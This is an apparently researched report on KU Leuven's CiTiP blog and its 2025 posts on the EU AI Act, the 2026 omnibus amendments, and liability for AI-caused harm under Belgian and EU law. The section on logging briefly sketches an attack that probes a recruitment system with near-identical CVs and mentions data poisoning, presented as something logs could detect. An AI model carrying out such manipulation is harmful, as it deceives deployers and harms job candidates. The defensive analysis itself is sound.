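# The CiTiP Blog at KU Leuven on the EU AI Act and AI liability

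## The blog, its contributors and the laws it interprets

The CiTiP Blog is a blog about European technology law, published by the Centre for IT & IP Law (CiTiP), a research centre in the Faculty of Law and Criminology at KU Leuven in Belgium. Its contributors comment under their own names on particular statutes, court rulings and official guidance. Many recent posts concern the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on AI systems and models. The others cover data protection, data sharing, cybersecurity and intellectual property.

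### The centre behind the blog

CiTiP grew out of two older centres, the Interdisciplinary Centre for Law and ICT (ICRI) and the Centre for Intellectual Property Rights (CIR). Jos Dumortier, a Leuven professor of ICT law, founded ICRI and was its first director, according to *EEMA Presents Lifetime Achievement Award to Jos Dumortier*, a notice from his law firm, Timelex. The law faculties of Leuven and of UFSAL, a university institution in Brussels, set up CIR in 1988, according to the French national library's *Centre de recherche en propriété intellectuelle. Belgique*. The two centres also ran a joint master's programme, which LEFIS's *Advanced Master of Intellectual Property Rights* advertised under the names of Dumortier and Frank Gotzen.

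The research register researchportal.be lists the present unit, *Research Unit KU Leuven Centre for IT & IP Law (CiTiP)*, from 1 July 2014. Dumortier became a member that day, but his entry in the register, *Jos Dumortier*, includes projects that had begun some weeks earlier, which suggests a merger or renaming rather than a new start. CiTiP itself counts from 1989 and celebrated its thirtieth anniversary with a conference in October 2019, announced in LEFIS's *CiTiP 30th anniversary* (2019). Links in a University of Edinburgh conference report (2019) show that CiTiP filed the speakers' slides under a web address that combines the names ICRI, CIR and CiTiP.

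Figures for the centre's size vary a good deal. KU Leuven's *RU CiTiP* (2024), a vacancy notice from mid-2024, gives over forty full-time researchers. KU Leuven's *RU CiTiP* (2025), a notice from April 2025, gives more than ninety researchers, while imec's *CiTiP* gives over 85. A November 2025 notice, also titled KU Leuven's *RU CiTiP* (2025), has the fullest breakdown: over seventy researchers and fellows, nine postdoctoral researchers, six professors and two expert staff, besides teaching assistants and administrators. These numbers add up to roughly imec's figure. The 2024 figure may leave out part-time staff and fellows, or may come from outdated text.

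Research projects pay for much of the work. The November notice lists funding from the EU's Horizon Europe and Digital Europe programmes, the Marie Curie fellowships, the Flemish research foundation FWO, Belgian and Flemish authorities, and contracts with individual partners. CPDP's *Abdullah Elbi*, a speaker's page from a yearly data protection conference in Brussels, also lists the Vancraesbeeck fund and imec, the Flemish research organisation for nanoelectronics and digital technology. Imec funds the project on which Elbi, a doctoral researcher at CiTiP, studies human oversight of AI agents under the AI Act. Senior staff have many such projects at once. The researchportal.be page *Peggy Valcke* lists 91 for Valcke, a professor of law and technology.

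This kind of funding can shape what researchers study. The April 2025 notice, for a doctorate on agricultural data, ties the thesis closely to the needs of a Flemish agricultural institute and its business partners. That is one position among many, and it does not show that any funder has influenced a blog post. But a reader who wants to know an author's interests would need to look up the author's projects as well as their employer.

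Jan De Bruyne, a professor of IT law, heads the centre. researchportal.be's *Jan De Bruyne* lists De Bruyne as responsible for CiTiP since 1 January 2024 and as a member since October 2019. SMU's *Jan De Bruyne* describes an earlier doctorate on the liability of third-party certifiers, who vouch for other firms' products, and a postdoctoral post at Ghent University on robots and tort law. Two other people have also been described as leading the centre. The Benelux trademark office, BOIP, introduces the intellectual property professor Marie-Christine Janssens as head in an undated interview, apparently from before 2024, and IViR's *Prof. P. Valcke* calls Valcke co-director.

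### How the blog runs

CiTiP's announcements and KU Leuven's vacancy notices don't give the blog's founding date, editor, submission rules or review procedure. The blog was running by 2024, because that year's vacancy notice mentions it and an outside institute lists posts from that year.

CiTiP treats blogging as outreach and as part of a researcher's job. The best evidence is the 2024 notice, which advertised research posts in a cybersecurity programme of the Flemish government. The tasks included communicating with non-lawyers, stakeholders and the wider public, for example through CiTiP's blog. Publishing in peer-reviewed journals was a separate task. Applicants could show that they wrote good English with blog entries, academic articles or client memos.

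KU Leuven also has a university-wide blog, KU Leuven blogt, with published rules. Its *About this blog* page invites all staff and students to contribute in their own names and assigns moderation to the university's press office. These rules apply only to that blog, not to CiTiP's. Because CiTiP's blog has no documented review step, it is safest to cite a post there as its author's signed opinion, not as a peer-reviewed article or a position of the centre.

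People outside CiTiP also write for the blog. The Geneva Academy, a Swiss institute for humanitarian law and human rights, runs a research project on devices that read or stimulate the brain. Its project page, *Neurotechnology and Human Rights*, lists two 2024 posts on the blog among the project's results. In October 2025 CiTiP announced another post on neurotechnology, written by Erica Harper. Harper was the Academy's Head of Research and Policy Studies in April 2025, according to the Academy's *Human Rights Concerns in Neurotechnology Examined in New Research Brief* (2025). Whether guests apply or are invited is not documented.

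### Sixteen posts from 2025

CiTiP announces new posts on the social network Bluesky, usually with the author's name, the title and a one- or two-sentence summary. Between 13 May and 4 November 2025, it announced sixteen posts. The table groups two-part posts together.

| Announced (2025) | Author | Subject | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 20 May | Marta Musidlowska, Matteo Frigeri | Who answers for personal data in a data space, a shared framework for exchanging data (two posts) | Data law |
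| 27 May | Victoria Hendrickx | The concept of trustworthy AI | AI |
| 10 June | Tatiana Duarte | Emotion recognition | AI |
| 10 June | Charlotte Somers, Koen Vranckaert | Ethical hacking under Belgian cybersecurity law | Other |
| 10 June | Arno Cuypers | Crime prediction | AI |
| 26 June and 1 July | Vladimir Apraxine | Civil society's role in rules for generative AI (two posts) | AI |
| 2 July | Francesca Portante d'Alessandro | Platforms for NFTs (unique digital tokens) and the Data Governance Act | Data law |
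| 2 September | Isabela Rosal | Access to public-sector information and its re-use | Data law |
| 9 September | Eyup Kun | The AI Act's logging duty as a source of cybersecurity data | AI |
| 19 September | Andrea Palumbo, Leander Stähler | Secure processing environments, controlled settings for working with sensitive data | Data law |
| 15 October | Erica Harper | Regulation of neurotechnology | Other |
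| 28 October | Marta Musidlowska | Digital health records and the choice to stay offline | Data law |
| 28 October | Elisabetta Biasin, Marie Kohoutova | Official guidance on AI-based medical devices | AI |
| 4 November | @manonvdh (Bluesky name) | Parts of products in EU design law | Other |

Seven of the sixteen posts deal with AI and six with data law. The remaining three cover design rights, neurotechnology and ethical hacking. None is mainly about liability for harm caused by AI, although De Bruyne specialises in it, so readers have to look for the centre's work on liability in its scholars' books and articles. The count covers only posts announced in the half-year ending in early November 2025, so it cannot show how the blog's interests have shifted over time.

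Seventeen people wrote these posts, and neither De Bruyne nor Valcke is among them. CiTiP's announcements do not include job titles, so they do not show how many of the seventeen were doctoral researchers, postdocs or professors. Judging by the make-up of the staff, junior researchers probably write a good part of the blog.

CPDP's page *Elisabetta Biasin* describes Biasin as an associate researcher at CiTiP who works on data, AI and cybersecurity law in healthcare. An older CPDP speaker page lists Biasin as a doctoral researcher with a thesis on what "accuracy" should mean in data protection and AI, and a role in two projects on healthcare AI. The post on medical devices therefore falls within Biasin's research area.

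For most of the other authors, the subject of their post is the best available guide to their field. Kun's post connects the AI Act to cybersecurity, and Somers and Vranckaert also wrote on security law. Musidlowska wrote or co-wrote three of the six data-law posts, more than anyone else wrote on any single subject. Harper, whose background is in human rights rather than IT law, is the clearest example of a guest author.

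### The AI Act and its timetable

Most of the laws these authors discuss are EU regulations or directives. A regulation applies directly in every member state, without a national law to implement it. A directive sets a result that each state must achieve through its own legislation, as Belgium did for the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity in October 2024.

The AI Act is a regulation that imposes duties based on what a system is for, with little regard to how it works inside. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, or on the deployer, which uses it professionally. A deployer outside the EU can also come under the Act if people in the EU use its system's output, as the Belgian legal news site Lexgo explains in *AI Act pioneering AI regulation in Europe*.

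Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, divides AI systems under the Act into four groups:

- Prohibited practices include social scoring. The Act also forbids building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or from CCTV, and it bans some forms of crime prediction, the subject of Cuypers's post.
- High-risk systems, for instance in recruitment or healthcare, are lawful only under strict conditions. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and put the system through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. Incident reporting follows afterwards. Kun's post concerns the logs. Duarte's deals with emotion recognition, which the Act treats as high-risk wherever it does not forbid it.
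- Limited-risk systems carry duties of transparency under Article 50. People must learn that they are dealing with a chatbot, for example, or that a video is a deepfake.
- Minimal-risk systems make up the rest and carry few or no duties.

General-purpose AI models fall outside this scheme. They can perform many tasks, and other firms build products on them. The Act gives their providers a separate set of duties, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises them. Apraxine's two posts are about this part of the Act, specifically who gets a say in the code of practice and the technical standards that turn broad duties into detailed ones.

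The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. In 2026 the EU changed several of these dates through the AI omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 13 March, and Parliament adopted its own on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026). The final text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, just before the high-risk duties were due to apply. The dates below come from three law firms' briefings: McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026), Houthoff's *AI Act* (2026) and Holla's *The AI Act explained*.

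| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; a duty on organisations to ensure that staff understand the AI they use |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties; powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content; a new ban on AI tools that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent |
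| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates |

The delay for stand-alone systems is sixteen months from the original date of 2 August 2026. According to Lexgo's *AI Act reloaded*, the reason is that companies cannot comply properly until the supporting infrastructure exists. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), a post on the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the omnibus only gave Brussels more time. The two views are compatible, because a postponement gives standards bodies time to finish their work but does not settle whether the duties are too heavy.

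According to McCann FitzGerald, besides moving dates, the omnibus also changed the overlap with product safety law, allowed limited processing of sensitive personal data under safeguards, widened exemptions for companies somewhat larger than small businesses, and centralised more enforcement in the AI Office.

All sixteen posts from 2025 predate these amendments. Any August 2026 date they give for stand-alone high-risk systems is now wrong, and their arguments about particular articles need checking against the current wording. The legal scholar Michael Veale has made this easier with *AI Act as amended by Omnibus (Recast, original and redline)*, an unofficial version of the Act that incorporates the changes.

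## What the posts argue about the AI Act

The seven AI posts of 2025 make six arguments, because Vladimir Apraxine's two make one together. The authors' views come from CiTiP's announcements, which rarely spell out the legal steps, so most links between a claim and a particular article are reconstructed from the Act itself. The current wording of the articles comes from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

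### Crime prediction

Arno Cuypers begins with a system that the UK Ministry of Justice is reportedly developing to predict homicides. The AI Act does not bind the UK, but Article 5(1)(d) restricts such systems within the EU. Cuypers argues that this ban has loopholes, and that black-box tools, biased data and vague rules could still lead authorities to label people as future criminals. Cuypers wants stronger safeguards.

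The ban applies only if three conditions hold at once, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a think tank's analysis of the European Commission's guidelines:

1. Someone markets an AI system, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
2. The system assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence.
3. It relies solely on profiling (the automated evaluation of personal aspects) or on an assessment of personality traits and characteristics.

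A further clause exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The loopholes probably lie in this clause and in the word "solely". Take a police force that wants a tool to predict burglaries:

| What the score rests on | Result under Article 5(1)(d) |
|---|---|
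| A resident's age, address, debts and school record | Banned, because profiling is the only basis |
| The same data, used to help officers who already suspect the resident because of fingerprints at a burgled house | Lawful, but high-risk |
| The same data plus one old arrest for theft | Uncertain |
| Burglary figures for each street, with no data on individuals | Outside the ban |

The third row is the hard case. Under the Commission's guidelines, any extra element must be real, substantial and meaningful, so a police force cannot escape the ban by adding a token fact. One way to apply this would be to remove the arrest and run the tool again. If the score falls only from 80 to 78 out of 100, profiling still accounts for nearly all of it. But the guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment, and a verified fact can itself be biased, since an arrest record depends partly on where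 the police patrol.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch justice ministry told the probation service to adjust or stop using OxRec, a tool that predicts reoffending, after an investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The service used it about 44,000 times a year, which at that rate would mean some 11,000 wrong assessments annually. People on probation usually have a criminal record, so a provider could argue that such a tool does not rely solely on profiling. eucrim's *Civil Rights Organisations Criticise Predictive Policing Projects* describes a British tool that combines officials' structured judgement with algorithmic predictions, and the maker of a tool like that could make the same argument.

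The best reply to Cuypers is that tools outside the ban are still regulated. If they assess individuals for the police, they normally count as high-risk, with duties on data quality, transparency and human oversight that directly address the black-box complaint. But three provisions weaken this reply. Under Article 43(2), the provider of such a tool checks its own compliance, without an outside body. Article 49(4) puts the tool's registration in a non-public part of the EU database. The AI omnibus delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027.

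The guidelines do not make the post out of date either. They date from 4 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, and Cuypers wrote four months later. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* acknowledges that they are not binding and that the Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. The omnibus did not change the wording of Article 5(1)(d).

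Campaigners share Cuypers's concern. Fair Trials' *Partial ban on predictive policing included in final EU AI Act* calls the ban partial. Statewatch's *Police racism and criminalisation across Europe increasingly fuelled by digital prediction* (2025) reports on prediction systems in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain. Because some of those systems predict places rather than people, their continued use shows how much crime prediction the ban leaves untouched, but not that the police are breaking the law.

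### Emotion recognition

Under Article 3(39), an emotion recognition system identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as images of the face. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not contain this ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. Other uses of emotion recognition, including by police, are high-risk. Article 50(3) requires deployers to tell people that such a system is being used on them, but exempts lawful uses to detect, prevent or investigate crime.

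Tatiana Duarte asks whether current research is enough to build a robust system of this kind, and whether police use is compatible with a fair trial. The first question matters legally because Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and Article 8 ties compliance to the acknowledged state of the art. Studies have found that facial systems rely on small datasets, miss cultural context and have error rates that vary with race.

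Developers often train emotion recognition systems on faces that annotators have labelled "angry" or "afraid". Matching those labels 95% of the time doesn't show how often the people in the pictures felt anger or fear. If facial expressions are a poor guide to feelings, better engineering will not solve this problem. Duarte's argument is much stronger if the problem lies in the measurement itself and not just in today's software.

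Emotion recognition bears on the right to a fair trial because defendants must be able to contest evidence. A defendant can dispute a fingerprint match by asking another expert to compare the prints. But if a system reports that the defendant felt fear when the police mentioned the victim, there is no independent record of the feeling to check. Marda and Jakubowska, writing for the rights groups ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, also argue that people have no way to disprove an emotion recognition system's conclusions about them. The Act's preamble covers part of this problem. *Person-Based Predictive Policing Under the AI Act* cites the preamble's warning that opaque or poorly documented police systems can hinder a fair trial and the presumption of innocence.

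One could answer that this is why the Act makes police systems high-risk, and that a judge can still exclude unreliable evidence. This answer is stronger for evidence in court than for investigations. If the police use an emotion score only to decide whom to question next, a judge may never see it. Duarte's fair-trial argument is also harder to apply in that case, because no one has offered the score as evidence.

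A second objection is that a case against police use that rests only on weak science would no longer hold if the science improved. *Teaching without emotions* argues that the ban in schools does not rest mainly on technical weakness, because even a perfectly accurate system would give institutions too much power over individuals. The same reasoning could extend to the police, who have more power over a suspect than a school has over a pupil.

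*Security, Affective Computing, and the Protection of the Free Mind* (Rinaldi, 2027) argues that security exemptions let emotion recognition spread from exceptional uses into routine government. According to PYMNTS's summary of his paper, Georgios Bouchagiar finds that the Act gives less protection than the European Parliament originally intended.

According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the omnibus rolled back nothing already in force, so the ban at work and in education still applies. The delay does affect police use, because until the high-risk duties start, officers must follow data protection and criminal procedure law but not the Act's accuracy requirements.

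### Logs as a source of security data

Eyup Kun's post is the most optimistic of the seven. Kun argues that the duty to keep logs, which exists mainly to protect safety and fundamental rights, will also produce valuable data for cybersecurity. Defenders could use the logs to detect anomalies, recognise AI-specific attacks and share knowledge about threats.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to be resilient to attacks, including data poisoning (tampering with training data) and inputs designed to make a model fail.

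Suppose an attacker wants to trick a recruitment system into ranking a weak candidate first. They submit hundreds of nearly identical CVs, changing a few words each time to see what raises the score. Each CV looks normal on its own, but a log of times, inputs and scores would reveal the series, and other companies could then look for the same pattern. Logs could also help detect poisoning, for instance if a system's decisions shift abruptly after an update.

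This only works if the logs contain the right details, which the Act does not guarantee. Article 12 requires records relevant to three purposes: identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring by the deployer. It does not list cybersecurity as a separate purpose. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, including the time of each use and the input data that led to a match. A recruitment system might therefore comply with logs that omit the text of the CVs, and the defender would not see the attack.

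Kun could reply that an attack on a high-risk system is often itself a risk, so the first purpose covers it, and that Article 15(5) calls for measures to detect attacks where appropriate. This is a reasonable reading. It does not remove the other limits:

- Six months may be too short to investigate poisoned data that causes harm a year later.
- The provider and the deployer may each hold half of the evidence, and the logging rules do not make them pool it with other companies.
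- Authorities can demand a provider's logs with a reasoned request, but must treat them as confidential.
- Logs often contain personal data, so data protection law restricts how long companies keep them and what else they do with them.

CiTiP calls the logs a "goldmine" in its announcement, which is too strong because the logging duty leaves most of their content open. Kun's main point still holds, because a company that must build logging systems anyway can add security details at a modest extra cost. The omnibus kept the logging duty but delayed its benefit, because the duty now starts only when the other high-risk duties do.

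### AI in medical devices

A medical device that contains AI can fall under both the AI Act and EU medical device law. It is high-risk if the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and if device law requires an outside body to assess the device. In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) published MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers on how the two laws fit together. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act* that the document covers risk, conformity assessment and planned changes to products. It also applies to accessories to medical devices and certain products without a medical purpose.

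Elisabetta Biasin and Marie Kohoutova argue that this MDCG guidance misses opportunities and leaves key gaps, and they make recommendations for the next version. CiTiP's announcement does not list the gaps or the recommendations, so it is unclear which of the MDCG's answers they reject.

Planned changes show why detailed guidance matters. Every three months, a manufacturer might retrain its program for finding tumours in scans. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. But for a system that keeps learning after its release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider set them out in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The manufacturer needs to know how precise that description must be. Each update could require a new assessment if the description is too vague, but the manufacturer may be unable to correct an error it did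 not foresee if the description must be very exact.

In their criticism, Biasin and Kohoutova assume that better guidance could have closed the gaps. That is plausible where a term is unclear, but only the legislature, not the MDCG, can remove a conflict between two regulations. The professional article *Navigating convergence and divergence* is more favourable, describing the guidance as a sign that the EU is refining device regulation rather than replacing it, so companies can build on their existing compliance systems.

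The omnibus has since changed much of what the guidance describes. The Commission must adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that specify where equivalent duties in product law may replace AI Act duties, provided that overall protection does not fall. Manufacturers no longer need a third-party assessment merely because their product contains a high-risk AI system. Assessment bodies that already work under device law have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

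*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the EU went further with machinery, moving it to a sectoral approach in which machinery law takes over most of the regulation of AI. Medical devices remain under both the AI Act and their own sectoral law, so Biasin and Kohoutova's call for clearer guidance is still relevant. But their post is probably the most dated of the seven, and any recommendation on overlapping duties now has to take the Commission's forthcoming rules into account.

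### Who writes the detailed rules

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and an "acceptable" remaining risk, and technical standards turn these words into tests and thresholds. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write the standards. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the duties the standard covers. Codes of practice serve a similar purpose for general-purpose AI models. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, providers could rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a standard was available.

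Vladimir Apraxine sees a serious weakness in this arrangement because the Act does not prevent an imbalance of power between companies and civil society organisations, such as consumer and human rights groups, when the detailed rules for generative AI are developed. The first post explains these mechanisms and the role civil society should play. The second examines the barriers to taking part in the code of practice and the standards. Apraxine recommends active engagement with the bodies that implement the Act.

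Companies have an advantage in such work because they know their own models and can pay engineers to attend meetings for months. *Beyond Code* (2024), a research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, also names technical discussions and private-sector influence as the main barriers for civil society. Article 56 of the Act's 2024 text contributed to the imbalance. It allowed the AI Office to invite model providers to participate in drawing up codes, while civil society, academia and others could "support the process".

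Standards can also determine whether anyone outside the company checks a system. Emotion recognition is in the biometric group of high-risk systems, and Article 43(1) lets providers in that group assess their own systems if they apply the relevant standards in full. Without standards or equivalent specifications, an outside body must take part. The people who write a standard for emotion recognition would have to answer Duarte's question about what accuracy means, and the resulting standard could make an outside check unnecessary.

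The Act has safeguards against one-sided standardisation. Article 40(3) requires participants in the process to seek balanced representation and effective participation of all stakeholders. If standards do not adequately address fundamental rights, Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own specifications after consulting an advisory forum. But the Commission does not have to do so, and groups that cannot spare the staff to take part benefit little from the right to participate.

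That is also a problem for Apraxine's call for more engagement, since organisations that lack money and expertise cannot easily act on it. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank, puts more of the burden on institutions and asks for open and public selection of civil society members for expert groups and standards work. Practical guides such as the European AI & Society Fund's (2024), which lists the provisions and institutions where groups can intervene, make it easier to take part but do not fund participation.

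The final code for general-purpose models, one half of Apraxine's subject, came out on 10 July 2025, only nine days after the second post. A Verfassungsblog (2025) contribution suggested that regulators could use the code as a benchmark even if not every provider signed it. If so, it matters more who wrote it. The omnibus, however, delayed the high-risk duties, which gave civil society more time to influence the high-risk standards.

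### What "trustworthy AI" means

Victoria Hendrickx argues that "trustworthy AI" has come to include so many aspects that it risks becoming an unattainable ideal, and she calls for more clarity and interdisciplinary research. Article 1 of the Act lists the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among its purposes, but none of the seventy definitions in Article 3 covers "trustworthy".

Aspects of trustworthiness can also conflict. The longer, more detailed logs that Kun would like make a system easier to investigate but store more information about the people it assesses. A company could call its product trustworthy because it keeps good records or because it protects privacy well, and either claim would have some basis.

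Hendrickx's criticism may matter little for compliance, since companies have to meet specific duties on risk, data, oversight and accuracy, not a general duty to be trustworthy. Article 9 also requires providers to consider how these requirements interact and to balance them appropriately. The criticism therefore has more force in public debate, research and marketing than in compliance disputes. The omnibus kept the phrase in Article 1 without defining it.

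### Common ground and differences

Most of the posts address something the Act leaves open, such as the meaning of "solely", the reliability of emotion recognition or the influence of companies over standards. Kun sees the logging duty as an opportunity, while Cuypers warns about vague rules on crime prediction. Biasin and Kohoutova want better guidance within the existing system. Duarte asks whether one permitted use can be compatible with a fair trial at all, a question that guidance or standards alone could not settle. Apraxine would change who helps write the rules, and Hendrickx wants to clarify the ideas behind them.

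## Who answers for harm and for personal data

The AI Act sets duties for companies but gives injured people no right to compensation. Someone harmed by an AI system has to sue under liability law, most of which is national. The centre's positions on liability come from articles and book chapters, not from the 2025 posts. Orian Dheu's project at the centre dealt with liability for crashes of autonomous vehicles, according to researchportal.be's *Orian Dheu*. Dheu wrote about AI's legal challenges on a blog other than CiTiP's.

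### Why AI errors are hard to prove

In a fault claim, the injured person normally has to prove the defendant's fault, the damage, and that the fault caused the damage. AI makes fault and causation harder to prove because the companies that built the system hold most of the evidence, the system may change as it learns, and different firms may have supplied the program, the training data and the hardware.

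Companies dislike the uncertainty too. In a 2020 survey, they ranked liability among the top three barriers to using AI, according to the European Parliament's *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence (AI Liability Directive)*, a summary of the Commission's 2022 proposal.

Suppose that in January 2027 a manufacturer releases a program for screening lung scans, and a Belgian hospital starts using it. The program marks one patient's scan as clear, and no radiologist looks at the scan. Ten months later a doctor finds a tumour, which has grown and become harder to treat.

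The patient has to show that someone's mistake led to the wrong report, and that the report made the illness worse. Doctors can help with the second point by estimating what earlier treatment would have achieved. The first is much harder to show, because the training data may have contained too few tumours of this kind, an update may have gone wrong, or the hospital may have set up its scanner badly. It is also possible that nobody made a mistake, since a program that finds 95 out of 100 tumours still misses five.

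### The claim under Belgian fault law

On 1 January 2025, Book 6 of Belgium's new Civil Code replaced rules on liability outside contract that had stood for more than two hundred years, as De Rey describes in *The Reform of Belgian Tort Law*. The reform makes it easier for patients to bring a claim. Patients usually have a contract with their hospital, and Belgian courts used to refuse most fault claims between contracting parties. Book 6 allows these claims unless the law or the contract provides otherwise. It also lets the patient sue the doctor directly. If the claim concerns physical injury, the defendant cannot rely on defences from the contract.

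A fault is either a breach of a legal rule that requires specific conduct or a failure to act as a cautious and reasonable person would. A court judging reasonable care can consider the foreseeability of the damage, the cost of preventing it, the state of technology, and good professional practice. The patient has a good case if the program's instructions required a radiologist to check every clear scan and the hospital skipped this step, but a much weaker one if the hospital followed the instructions. A Belgian court once held a hospital liable for burns from an outdated heating pad without a proper thermostat, but a hospital is not at fault merely because it lacks equipment that few others have yet.

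The manufacturer could argue that another round of testing would have cost a great deal and caught very few extra tumours. That may be enough to avoid liability, even though the scan report was wrong. Complying with regulations helps the manufacturer but does not rule out liability, because Belgian courts can require more care than the regulations do. They have done so, for example, with a demolition contractor who followed the conditions of a permit.

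A breach of the AI Act could count as a fault in itself, but only where the Act requires specific conduct. Article 26 requires deployers to take "appropriate" measures to follow a system's instructions, so a court would still have to ask what a reasonable hospital would have done. For AI in medical devices, the high-risk duties don't apply until August 2028, so they wouldn't cover this patient's case. Technical standards and codes of practice may also matter because they are evidence of good professional practice. The documents discussed in Apraxine's posts could therefore influence who counts as negligent, even where following them is voluntary.

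Book 6 excuses a defendant who could not possibly have complied with the rule. A manufacturer might argue that nobody could have foreseen what an opaque system would do. But anyone who sells a system with unpredictable errors can foresee that it will sometimes make them. For a diagnostic program, this counterargument seems stronger, because the manufacturer should have measured how often the program misses tumours.

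Book 6 helps the patient most through its rules on causation. The basic test is whether the damage would still have occurred if the defendant had acted lawfully. When this is uncertain, Article 6.22 grants partial compensation in proportion to the likelihood that the fault caused the damage. Suppose a hospital is at fault for not having a radiologist check a scan, and the delay in finding the tumour cost the patient €100,000. If a radiologist would have spotted the tumour in seven out of ten such scans, the hospital would owe €70,000. Article 6.23 applies a similar rule when several parties each created the risk and nobody can establish which one caused the harm.

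The new rules in Book 6 were not designed with AI in mind. The preparatory documents mention AI only once, in connection with product liability, so the courts will have to work out how the rules apply to AI.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 and formally withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. It would have kept the requirement of fault but made claims easier to prove. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* reproduces the proposal's first article, which covers access to evidence about high-risk systems and the burden of proof in fault-based claims outside contract.

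A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence if the claimant had plausible grounds to suspect that the system had caused damage. The court could have ordered only what was necessary and proportionate, and would have had to protect confidential information. The patient might have asked for the program's test results on small tumours and its update history. If the defendant refused, the court could have presumed that the defendant had breached the relevant duty of care.

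The proposal also contained a presumption of causation, which applied under three conditions:

1. The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it.
2. It was reasonably likely that this fault had influenced the system's output or its failure to produce one.
3. The claimant had shown that the output, or the lack of it, led to the damage.

The court would then have presumed that the fault caused the output, unless the defendant rebutted this. For a high-risk system, the defendant could also have avoided the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link.

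If the disclosed files had shown that the manufacturer skipped a legally required test on small tumours, the patient could have used this to prove fault without needing an expert to trace the error through the program's code. The patient would still have had to prove that an earlier diagnosis would have made a difference. If the files had shown careful testing throughout, the claim against the manufacturer would probably have failed.

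### The Product Liability Directive

Under the new Product Liability Directive, the patient has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault, so even a careful manufacturer can be liable. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Products sold earlier remain under the old directive, as Lexis+ explains. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the old rules cover software sold on its own, and the Belgian law implementing them covers only tangible goods. The new directive expressly includes software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

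Using the program does not by itself make the hospital liable under the directive. According to EUbusiness, the patient can claim against the manufacturer or, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, against the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative. To claim against the hospital for carelessness, the patient still has to rely on national fault law.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The court can consider how the manufacturer presented the product and whether the product keeps learning after release. A program that detects tumours is therefore not defective just because it misses one. If the manufacturer advertised that the program finds 99% of tumours and it finds only 90%, the patient has a much better argument that it is defective. A competitor's better program does not make this one defective.

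Articles 9 and 10 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) set the rules on evidence. Once the patient has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The malfunction rule will rarely help here, because a wrong scan report looks just like a correct one. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

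The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence is limited for software because the relevant period includes the time during which the manufacturer keeps control of the product, for instance by being able to send updates. A manufacturer that could have learned of a problem in June and corrected it remotely cannot rely only on what was known when the product was released in January.

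| | Belgian fault law | Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the patient can sue | Hospital, doctor or manufacturer | The same parties, under national fault law | Manufacturer, or its importer or representative in the EU |
| What went wrong | Carelessness or breach of a specific rule | The same, but a court could presume it if the defendant withheld evidence | A defect, even if the manufacturer was careful |
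| Link to the missed tumour | Proof, or partial compensation if the link is uncertain | Presumed if the fault probably influenced the report | Likelihood can be enough if proof is excessively difficult |
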